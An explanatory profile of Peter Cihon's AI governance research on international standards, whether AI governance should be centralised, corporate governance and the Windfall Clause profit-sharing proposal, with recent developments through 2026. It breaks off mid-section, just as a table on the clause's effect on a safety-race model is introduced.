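# Peter Cihon on AI standards, corporate governance and the Windfall Clause

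## Who Peter Cihon is and what problem the work addresses

Peter Cihon is a researcher and policy adviser in AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2021 he published, mostly with co-authors, on ways of steering AI development that do not depend on any single country's laws. These ways include international technical standards, global institutions, a binding promise by AI companies to give away extreme profits, and pressure on companies from inside and outside. He later led AI policy at the software company GitHub and then joined the US government body that tests commercial AI models.

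### Career

Cihon has a bachelor's degree from Williams College in Massachusetts and an M.Phil. in technology policy from the University of Cambridge. His first research was on internet access in South Asia, according to a short biography (*Peter Cihon*) from TechCongress, a US technology-policy fellowship programme.

By April 2019 Cihon was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He still listed that affiliation on a conference paper in February 2020. He also consulted for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the research organisation of his later co-author Seth Baum.

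Cihon led AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. He also advised the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. TechCongress lists these roles without dates. GitHub's *Fighting for developers* presents the company's policy work as advocacy for programmers, so its official submissions from Cihon's time there show the company's position, not necessarily his. An undated research profile, *Peter Cihon*, gives a better idea of his own interests after the Oxford papers. It lists the geopolitics of open-source AI and a project on how existing law could keep humans in control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

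Cihon's most recent known post is senior advisor at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with responsibility for industry partnerships and standards development. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. It evaluates AI models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

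Cihon probably still works there, but this is unconfirmed. TechCongress listed him in the post in March 2026. The latest dated evidence of him at the agency is *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026), a digest of public comments on the security of AI agents by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues. NIST published it on 18 May 2026, with Cihon listed last of five authors.

The agency has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) reported the Commerce Secretary's plan to turn it into CAISI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "era of super intelligence". By late November, probably because of the order, the agency's web page had a new title, NIST's *Center for Advancing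 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some federal agencies still wrote "AI". Cihon's known work at the agency appeared under the name CAISI.

### Main works

Cihon alone wrote the earliest of the main works, *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). This GovAI technical report argues for using existing international standards bodies to spread safe practice in AI research. That July he presented a shorter version of the argument to diplomats and officials in *AI & Global Governance* (2019), an article for the United Nations University.

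Cihon wrote the later works with others. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether the world needs one central institution for AI or can manage with many. The three contributed equally and drew the order of their names at random. Maas was then at the University of Copenhagen and GovAI, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

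Cullen O'Keefe, also at GovAI, led the work on the Windfall Clause, a promise that AI firms would make in advance to donate part of any extremely large future profits. Cihon is third of six authors on the short paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), and second of the same six on the full report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which GovAI published that January.

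In 2021 Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum published "Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest". Corporate governance is how people direct and control a company. It includes the formal powers of boards and shareholders and, in this paper, the influence of outsiders such as journalists and campaigners. The paper surveys what each of these groups can do to change an AI company's conduct.

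### Who pays for safety

Much of this work starts from a mismatch between who pays for caution and who benefits from it. Suppose two rival labs are building similar AI systems, and each could spend $10 million on extra safety testing. Each lab's testing would lower the chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry. That lower risk is worth $6 million to each lab, whichever one paid for the testing, and something more to the public.

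| | The rival tests | The rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab tests** | gains $2 million | loses $4 million |
| **The lab does not test** | gains $6 million | gains nothing |

The lab is $4 million better off without the testing, whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same payoffs. So neither tests, both end with nothing instead of $2 million each, and the public loses its share of the benefit too. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cihon uses the case of a polluter, who harms other people and has no reason of its own to obey a pollution standard. His solution is an institution that changes the payoffs. In the lab example, a penalty of more than $4 million for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice, and so would a reward of the same size available only to labs with tested systems.

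Labs have private reasons to test their products, since customers avoid ones that fail. Cihon expected market incentives to draw companies into writing standards for AI products without much outside help. He was concerned about work far from any sale, especially basic research, where there are no customers to ask for precautions.

Safety work also takes time, and a lab that delays a release to make it safer may lose the market to one that does not wait. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) starts from earlier mathematical models in which firms racing towards very powerful AI come under strong pressure to deploy it before it is safe. The models' results follow from assumptions about how firms compete, so they are weaker evidence than a record of what firms have done.

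The same logic can apply between countries. If one government requires expensive testing and its neighbour does not, AI companies have a reason to move to the neighbour, and the first government then has a reason to relax its rules. Cihon feared that this could become a "race to the bottom in regulatory stringency", in which governments would compete for the AI industry with subsidies and national strategies, and oversight would not keep up. The possible harms he listed range from biased systems to threats to human survival. He presented this as a long-term danger and argued from incentives, without naming a country that had already loosened its rules to attract AI firms. As evidence, he cited a survey by Baum, which found that labs pursuing advanced AI were spread around the world and differed widely in their safety procedures.

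The Windfall Clause addresses a related mismatch, in which everyone bears the risks of developing powerful AI while a few companies collect the profits. Competition matters there too, so one of O'Keefe and colleagues' design requirements is that a firm that promises to give money away can still compete with firms that have promised nothing.

### Why not rely on national law?

In 2019, most writing on AI policy was about national strategies, new international initiatives or the policies of individual companies, as GovAI noted in its summary of *Standards for AI Governance*. Cihon and his co-authors had several reasons to study other approaches.

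The most obvious problem is that a national law may do little about a lab in another country. A country that acts alone also risks losing firms. O'Keefe and colleagues argued similarly that automation could eliminate jobs in countries that cannot tax the company responsible, but that the company could promise to send money across borders.

Expertise was another reason to work through standards bodies. Legislators hear from specialists mainly through testimony and written comments, and Cihon noted that testimony often has no effect on the law and that legislative staff rarely have narrow technical knowledge. In a standards body, specialists write the standards themselves. He thought AI researchers who wanted to influence rules around the world could use their time more efficiently there.

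Another problem was that international agreement among governments, the obvious alternative to national law, was going slowly. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The G7 group of large economies rejected the plan in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD, where they were still under way when Cihon and colleagues wrote. In his July 2019 article, Cihon noted that the OECD's data-privacy principles took nearly 40 years to gain real force, whereas standards normally take no more than four years from start to publication. The comparison is uneven because it measures how long the principles took to gain force but only how long standards take to be published, and companies are usually free to ignore a published standard. Cihon acknowledged in the same article that malicious actors could disregard a standard that wasn't enforced.

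The Windfall Clause, at least, also relied on a private promise for a political reason. O'Keefe and colleagues allowed that taxing extreme AI profits might be better overall, but a willing firm can make a promise without the political majority that a tax needs.

Cihon still saw a role for government. He expected many AI policies to fit local and national circumstances, and he counted on national law, public purchasing and trade treaties to give standards much of their force.

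### From voluntary rules to binding ones

A standard is an agreed, written guide to how a product or process should be. One standard sets out how devices connect over Wi-Fi, and another sets the dimensions of shipping containers so that they fit ships and cranes everywhere. Standards can also describe how an organisation should run itself. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, covers the management of information security.

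Experts from companies, universities and governments write such documents in international standards bodies. The three most relevant here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with a standards arm. They work by consensus, which in practice does not require every expert to agree. Small changes to a draft are often enough to persuade objectors.

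Certification lets outsiders know whether a company meets a standard. Under ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, an independent auditor inspects the company regularly and issues a certificate if it passes. Cihon reports that the process can cost more than $100,000 for a single facility. Companies pay because the certificate improves their standing with regulators. In the example of the two labs, the certificate is a reward that only a lab that takes the precautions can get. Some companies certify themselves instead, which is cheaper but gives outsiders less reason to trust them, although a regulator may later check the claim.

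Standards are voluntary unless a law, a treaty or a customer's contract makes them binding. The main treaty on safety at sea, for example, refers to ISO product standards. The Windfall Clause would also work by contract. Firms could choose whether to sign, but any that did would owe the money. Many AI companies had already published ethical principles by 2019, and O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to turn that kind of declaration into a legal commitment.

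All these arrangements need an identifiable developer whom someone can inspect, certify or sue. That is harder with open-source software, which Cihon's work at GitHub concerned, because its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. The word "open" is less precise for AI, because a model consists mostly of weights, the numerical parameters that its developer sets by training it on data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Z.ai, for instance, released the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to NIST. Full open source also requires a licence that permits free use and change, and access to more of what went into building the model, such as the training code. In either case, other people can run and alter their own copies, and a certificate or promise from the original developer does not cover what they do with them.

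## International standards, and whether AI needs one central institution

In his 2019 report, Cihon distinguished network standards from enforced standards. Firms follow a network standard willingly because each gains when others follow it too. An enforced standard protects other people from harm, and a firm gains by ignoring it unless someone checks. Cihon also distinguished product standards from process standards, which describe how an organisation runs its work, giving four categories in all.

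| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management that reassures customers abroad (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced** | CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

A standard for safe AI research would be an enforced process standard. Cihon thought one was unlikely to appear unless AI researchers made a concerted effort to create it.

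### How a standard spreads

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. A researcher who wants to influence its work usually starts in a national committee that mirrors it. The American one is open to any US national whom the standards would materially affect. National bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. An organisation can also write a specification itself and take it to ISO later, as Adobe did with the PDF format.

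Cihon recommended SC 42 over IEEE, although IEEE's working groups are easier to join. Governments have more say at ISO and IEC, and he found regulations that require ISO standards but none that require IEEE ones.

Standards are voluntary, so much of the 2019 report is about how they come to be adopted. Trade law formally has the widest reach. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a new standard can open an older national law to challenge. But the agreement does not force a country to regulate, and it allows exceptions for urgent safety or national security problems. Governments also rarely litigate under it. For 2015, Cihon cites about 25,000 notices of national rules and 6 disputes.

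Governments can also write a standard into national law, as Brazil, China and India have done, or use one in purchasing. A project manager at the US Department of Defense may cite a standard in a request for bids, put it in the contract and use it to judge the contractor's work.

Multinational companies can spread a standard beyond the country that requires it. If one large market makes a standard compulsory, a company may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere, and it then has a reason to lobby other governments to impose them on its local rivals. For example, after US environmental law restricted its products, DuPont pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Big companies also require their suppliers to meet standards. A firm that follows a standard may pay less for insurance or be safer from lawsuits.

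All these routes are weakest for fundamental research, where Cihon most wanted precautions and where there are no customers to demand them. The WTO agreement covers only products and the processes tied to them, and scholars disagree about whether it applies to digital goods with no physical form.

### What the environmental standard achieved

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, is Cihon's main evidence that firms will pay to meet an enforced standard. In 2017, firms held over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification was expensive. The standard also spread sustainable practices to middling firms that did not market themselves as green.

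Cihon conceded that ISO 14001 had clearly not solved larger environmental problems, and he expected standards to be only a partial solution for AI too. The figures also only count certificates, which show that a company has a system for managing its effects on the environment. A company with a good system can still pollute heavily. Similarly, a lab could be certified for its safety procedures and still build a dangerous model.

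### A safety standard for AI research

Cihon first proposed a modest version, in which researchers would fill in a checklist before starting a project. They would record exactly what the system should do, what they had done to make it robust and how they would check its behaviour. He thought even tentative practices were better than none, provided nobody expected too much of them.

The checklist could later grow into a family of standards. One would define categories of risk, as functional safety standards already do in other industries, and another would list the precautions for each category. Others would cover certification and monitoring. An outside body would certify the lab and could check its claims by tracking in real time how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware. Cihon acknowledged that this kind of enforcement might be new.

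He also wanted a standard way to measure what an AI system can do. Regulators could use it to judge how dangerous a system was, and governments could base treaties on it. He modeled the idea on ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement.

Standards work depends on people who know the technology, but in 2019 Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee, and the British committee had none. Cihon advised labs to train staff in standards work and join early, before AI standards became as politicised as those for 5G mobile networks, where the United States and China were competing for influence.

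### Standards in practice since 2019

Companies' frontier safety frameworks are the closest thing to Cihon's safety standard today. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed. A typical framework lists levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take at each level. This structure is much like Cihon's risk categories and measures. But each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them, and auditors have no common text against which to certify all the frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, which gives these documents some legal weight but does not make them a shared standard.

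ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, in 2023. It covers how an organisation governs its AI work, and independent auditors can certify compliance. In that respect it resembles ISO 14001 more than the research standard Cihon had in mind.

In an important test of whether national or regional law would adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems have a quality management system. It did so because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

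So Europe is writing its own standards, and they are late. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A standard is harmonised once the Commission has requested it and then approved it in the EU's Official Journal. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

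Cihon had thought of law as a way to give standards force, but in Europe the law also depended on the standards. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were delayed. The duties for uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery start in August 2028.

European standards take six years on average to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut that to four years. It had originally allowed less than two years for the AI standards.

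General-purpose models, which include the leading labs' large language models, have no harmonised standard. The European Parliament noted that the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission instead directs developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance.

Standards work in the United States is still mostly voluntary. CAISI, where Cihon became a senior advisor, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Protocols that let one company's agent work with another's are network standards, and they should spread easily because every company has a reason to adopt them. Security standards are harder to spread, because a badly secured agent can harm people other than its owner, and CAISI cannot compel a company to protect them.

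### Should standards bodies make public choices?

Many companies have since joined the committees, at least in Europe, and campaigners object. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that corporations are working behind closed doors to write the rules for their own products, including rules meant to protect people's fundamental rights. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, cites the group's finding that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee on AI came from companies or consultancies.

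The objection would matter even if the committee were evenly balanced. Suppose a standard must limit how much more often a hiring system wrongly rejects women than men. Engineers can measure the difference, but they have no special expertise in how much of it a society should accept. Once the EU has approved the standard, a company that meets it can presume it has obeyed the law.

Cihon knew that standards are political. He noted that technical arguments can support several versions of the same standard, each with different winners. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it put its experts on several national committees. Cihon used this example to show what one motivated company could achieve, but a company that wants weak safety rules could do the same.

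The European Commission disputes that industry controls the committee. It cites a questionnaire launched by a committee task group in March 2025, which showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because someone labelled "independent" in one could be labelled a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's membership list omits employers.

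The Commission also points out that trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses have representatives on the committee, and that the Commission reviews every finished standard before approving it. EU governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission argues that industry must play a central part because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

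Mueller and Yoo (2025) offer a more general defence in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They accept that industry can capture a standards body and that the process may lack democratic control, but they argue that standards bodies should be compared with real governments rather than an ideal regulator. Democratic procedures are often slow, and the people best placed to represent public values tend to lack the technical skill to write workable rules.

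That is a good argument for letting committees decide how to test a system, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much harm is acceptable, because a legislature could set the limit and leave the measurement to the experts. Secrecy is even harder to defend. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in drafting the EU's AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

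### One institution or many

By 2020, several UN agencies, the OECD and a UN forum on weapons were dealing with parts of AI internationally, alongside standards bodies. Cihon and two colleagues asked whether governments should place AI under one umbrella institution (centralisation) or leave it fragmented among many, which they treated as a matter of degree. They looked at how earlier regime complexes, the scholarly term for several overlapping international arrangements on one issue, had fared in trade, the environment and arms control.

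Two considerations favour a central body, and one is political power. The WTO has so much authority over trade that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance has no such centre, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

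The other argument for a central institution is efficiency. With many institutions, each needs its own staff, including machine-learning experts, who are in short supply, and participants have to travel to more meetings. A large company can afford that more easily than a poor country or a campaign group.

One argument Cihon and colleagues made against centralisation is that big institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. Their example is the trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates how much adding parties slows negotiations, since the later round also covered services and intellectual property. The talks show that large and ambitious negotiations are slow, but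 because both rounds took place within a single forum, they don't show that several small institutions would have achieved more.

A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, everything it covers fails with it. But having many institutions may not prevent capture, because powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting.

Strict rules also deter countries from joining. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later withdrew anyway. The countries with the most advanced AI may be the least willing to accept limits on it. A central institution would probably have to choose between strict rules and broad membership. Separate agreements on narrower questions might achieve more, because a major power could join some and stay out of others.

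Forum shopping, in which a government or campaign picks the institution most likely to give it what it wants, can help or hurt. Rich countries got the intellectual property rules they wanted by moving the issue from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines also changed forums when talks stalled, which led to the Ottawa Treaty.

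It is unclear whether one central institution or several separate ones would coordinate AI governance better. A single institution can keep its own rules consistent, but separate ones sometimes learn to work together and try out different approaches along the way. Many regional and sectoral trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades, which may be too slow for AI.

### A fate worse than fragmentation

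Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a manageable set of issues could be better than many separate ones, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective institution can block better ones, and if it fails publicly, governments may give up on the idea of a central body. To reduce the risk, they suggested rules that expire unless members renew them, and a structure that members can add parts to later.

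In a follow-up, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp applied the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their recommendations did not change.

Cihon and his coauthors expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and wanted someone, perhaps the OECD or a UN coordinating board, to monitor it. The monitor would check whether different institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions coordinate, and whether anyone is filling the gaps. It could survey experts, map which institutions cite each other, and use software to look for contradictions between documents. The plan sets no threshold for how much conflict, or how large a gap, would justify a central body, so two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

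Recent events offer some evidence on all three questions. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is a clear case of conflict, because a company certified under the international standard may still have to build a different management system for Europe. The main development on coordination and gaps came in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue in which governments and others can discuss AI governance. The panel assesses evidence, and its remit excludes military uses. Neither body can make binding rules. This fits the trade-off between membership and strictness, since governments can easily support institutions that require so little of them. The panel may give governments a common source of facts, but authority over AI is as scattered as before.

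A 2024 working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, agrees that some fragmentation is inevitable but argues that proposals for AI institutions often borrow models from other fields without examining whether they fit. It adds that few experts have studied how rivalry between states will limit what is possible. The first criticism partly applies to Cihon and colleagues, because their evidence comes mostly from trade and the environment. They anticipated the second, noting that the WTO and the World Bank had the express support of the United States and may owe their strength more to that support than to their design. If so, even a well-designed AI institution would achieve little without the countries that lead in the technology.

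## The Windfall Clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

A firm that signs a Windfall Clause makes its promise to a distributor, an organisation that would receive any windfall money and spend it for humanity's benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Shareholders would keep profits up to a ceiling of perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everyone would share the rest. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe developed the idea into a detailed proposal in their 2020 report.

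Firms would have to sign early, when each gives up little because nobody knows which company, if any, will earn a windfall. A company that already expects one has much more to lose and will probably refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues also thought people would negotiate better terms in calm times than after a few of them had become vastly richer than the rest.

### Why society and firms might want it

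"The Windfall Clause" warned that AI could eventually do almost any job better than a person, which would leave many people unemployable. Poorer countries might also lose the chance to grow by offering cheap labour. The paper did not predict this outcome, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

AI could concentrate wealth even if most jobs survive. When machines replace workers, more of a company's income goes to its owners, and economies of scale may let a few firms dominate the AI industry. Their shareholders could gain political power too. Windfall payments would distribute some of this wealth more widely and support people while the economy changed, which might prevent unrest.

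Firms might sign the clause to gain goodwill, attract recruits and reduce political risk. A government may be less inclined to seize a foreign company that has promised to share its profits with that country's people. On recruitment, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. This is a correlation with a firm's whole reputation, so a single promise about a remote event would probably have a much smaller effect.

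### How much a firm would owe

The Windfall Function sets the payment. The authors offered the version below as an illustration. It works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. Profits are annual and before tax, and gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice owed |
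|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the profit.

A signatory always keeps more by earning more, because each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold. The 1% bracket costs about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and it gives the distributor practice while the sums are small. The early payments would also help show a court that the firm intended to be bound.

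When the report came out, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm above the 0.1% threshold, with a 2018 profit of $111 billion in an $86 trillion world economy. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion. Both figures are after tax. The formula uses profit before tax, but Apple fell below the threshold on that measure too.

Several technology companies have now made profits above the clause's threshold. The International Monetary Fund put world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion, so a firm would start to owe money at a profit of about $117 billion. The table applies the formula to financial years that ended between June 2025 and January 2026.

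| Company | Pre-tax profit | Share of world output | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $159 billion | 0.14% | about $420 million |
| Nvidia | about $141 billion | 0.12% | about $240 million |
| Apple | about $133 billion | 0.11% | about $160 million |
| Microsoft | about $124 billion | 0.11% | about $70 million |

Together the four would have owed less than $1 billion on more than $550 billion of profit. To reach the 20% bracket, a firm would need to earn about $1.17 trillion in a year, more than seven times Alphabet's profit.

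The formula also raises far less if several firms share the windfall. In today's economy, one firm with profits of 4.5% of world output would owe about $830 billion. Five firms with profits of 0.9% each would owe about $47 billion in total, though their combined profits would be the same. The brackets therefore work much better if one AI company dominates than if several become very rich.

### May directors sign?

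Directors have to act in the company's interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there generally defer to directors' business decisions but require corporate gifts to be reasonable. They use the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a settlement that included a gift worth between 7% and 17% of the company's net income.

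*The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and compares the promise to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

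To estimate the cost, the authors assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise cost $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.

This argument weakens quickly as a windfall gets closer. With a 10% chance of the same payments starting in ten years, the expected cost is about $207 billion. The company would also be worth far more by then, so directors could still point out that they had promised less than a tenth of the expected windfall. But they could no longer call the cost small. They would need to show benefits on a similar scale, and goodwill and easier recruitment might not be enough.

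A firm that signed early would be better protected against shareholder lawsuits, because shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue. Under Delaware precedent, later payments under an old contract do not restart that period. No court has ruled on a Windfall Clause, so all of this is a prediction.

### Who would spend the money?

*The Windfall Clause* sets four aims for the distributor. It should do as much good as possible with each dollar. It should be accountable, for example by publishing its reasons for large grants. It should be legitimate, which means giving people everywhere some say. And firms should find it acceptable, perhaps because they get public credit or some influence over the spending.

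These aims conflict. A fund run by experts could spend the money where it saves the most lives, but most people would have little control over it. A trust that treated every living person as an equal beneficiary would be easier to defend as fair, but if 10 billion people shared the $488 billion, each would get about $49 a year, too little to replace anyone's wages.

Giving firms influence also has a drawback. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that a chief executive who expected to direct the money might race harder to win it. The clause's authors mostly avoid this in their sketches by sending the money to a fund or trust outside the firm's control.

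### Would firms sign, and would they pay?

A firm with a real chance of a windfall has a reason not to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company with such profits would face public anger and perhaps heavy taxes or nationalisation anyway, and that signing brings goodwill immediately, while any payment is far off. But they admit that a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises, so the clause may attract the companies least likely to owe anything.

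A signatory might also try to move its profits elsewhere. "The Windfall Clause" proposes counting the profits of all the signatory's subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. If the firm sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. This holds only if both sides know what the technology is worth. A firm could sell early, while the price was still too low to trigger a large payment.

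The AI researcher Jan Leike doubted that any drafting could close every loophole. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike imagined a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause. If the drafters had spent $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. Leike put the ratio below a thousand to one in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners who mostly represented themselves.

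Leike's numbers fit a clause that takes nearly everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative formula, the same firm would owe about $2 trillion in today's economy, still a huge incentive to look for loopholes. A commenter replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, since the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge. That is probably true of a trial, but a firm with trillions of dollars could also lobby to change the law. The authors suggested giving distributors shares in the firm, paying their legal fees and giving them access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

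### What a court could do about a broken promise

John Bridge, then a law student, raised a more specific problem in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. Bridge looked at English law, where the usual remedy for breach of contract is money to compensate the other side for its loss. If a firm breaks the agreement shortly before a windfall, the distributor has to prove that the windfall was coming. A judge who considers the windfall "remote speculation" will award nothing for it.

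A court can sometimes order a firm to do what it promised, but usually not when money would be an adequate substitute. It also will not make the firm break a contract with an outsider who bought the technology in good faith. For a firm close to a windfall, breaking the promise would therefore often be cheaper, because the firm would swap a certain payment for a small chance of having to make the same payment plus legal fees.

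Bridge suggested having a panel of experts estimate the damages, or having the firm promise a special class of shares, since courts are more willing to order a firm to hand those over. Another idea was a contract term in which both sides agree that a windfall is a real possibility, but Bridge thought a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. Bridge shelved the project in 2023 and never established how far the problem extends beyond England.

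O'Keefe and colleagues had argued that an American court would treat the promise as binding and would be unlikely to let shareholders block the payments. Neither point answers Bridge's question about how much a court would award after a firm had already sold the technology.

Competition law is a smaller risk. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge warned that the UK regulator might treat the clause as an unlawful understanding between rivals if firms publicly urged each other to sign. Bridge thought this unlikely but advised firms not to advertise that they had signed. A firm that followed the advice would lose much of the goodwill that was supposed to make signing worthwhile.

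### Investment and tax

The clause could also discourage investment. Commenting on *FHI Report*, the online announcement of the proposal, a former equity analyst writing as Larks gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. After a 25% corporate tax and a 50% windfall payment, the investor keeps 5%, probably too little to justify the risk. The 50% rate is the highest in the proposal and applies only to profits above 10% of world output. At the 20% rate, the investor would keep 11%.

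The authors had suggested protecting new investors by exempting their shares from the clause. Larks pointed out that a start-up could then sign, raise money by issuing exempt shares for years, and end up with the clause covering about 1% of the company. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat but thought its benefits probably outweighed the loss.

O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy, and governments are better at collecting money. But a national tax would mostly benefit the country that collected it, probably a rich one, so they wanted only a well-designed global tax to replace the clause.

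### Could the clause make AI safer?

The 2020 report was mainly about fairness. Bova and colleagues asked whether sharing the prize would also make firms more careful. In their model, each firm has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

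The result depends on enmity, which is how much firms mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a firm values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second firm divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

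A clause makes the winner donate a share of the prize. Firms then mind losing less, because the winner keeps less and everyone values the donations to some degree. If *t* is the share donated and *d* is how much firms dislike the donations, on the same scale from 0 to 1, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*). The table continues the example with *d* at 0.2. The last column gives the winner's expected payoff, where winning safely and keeping the whole prize is worth 1.

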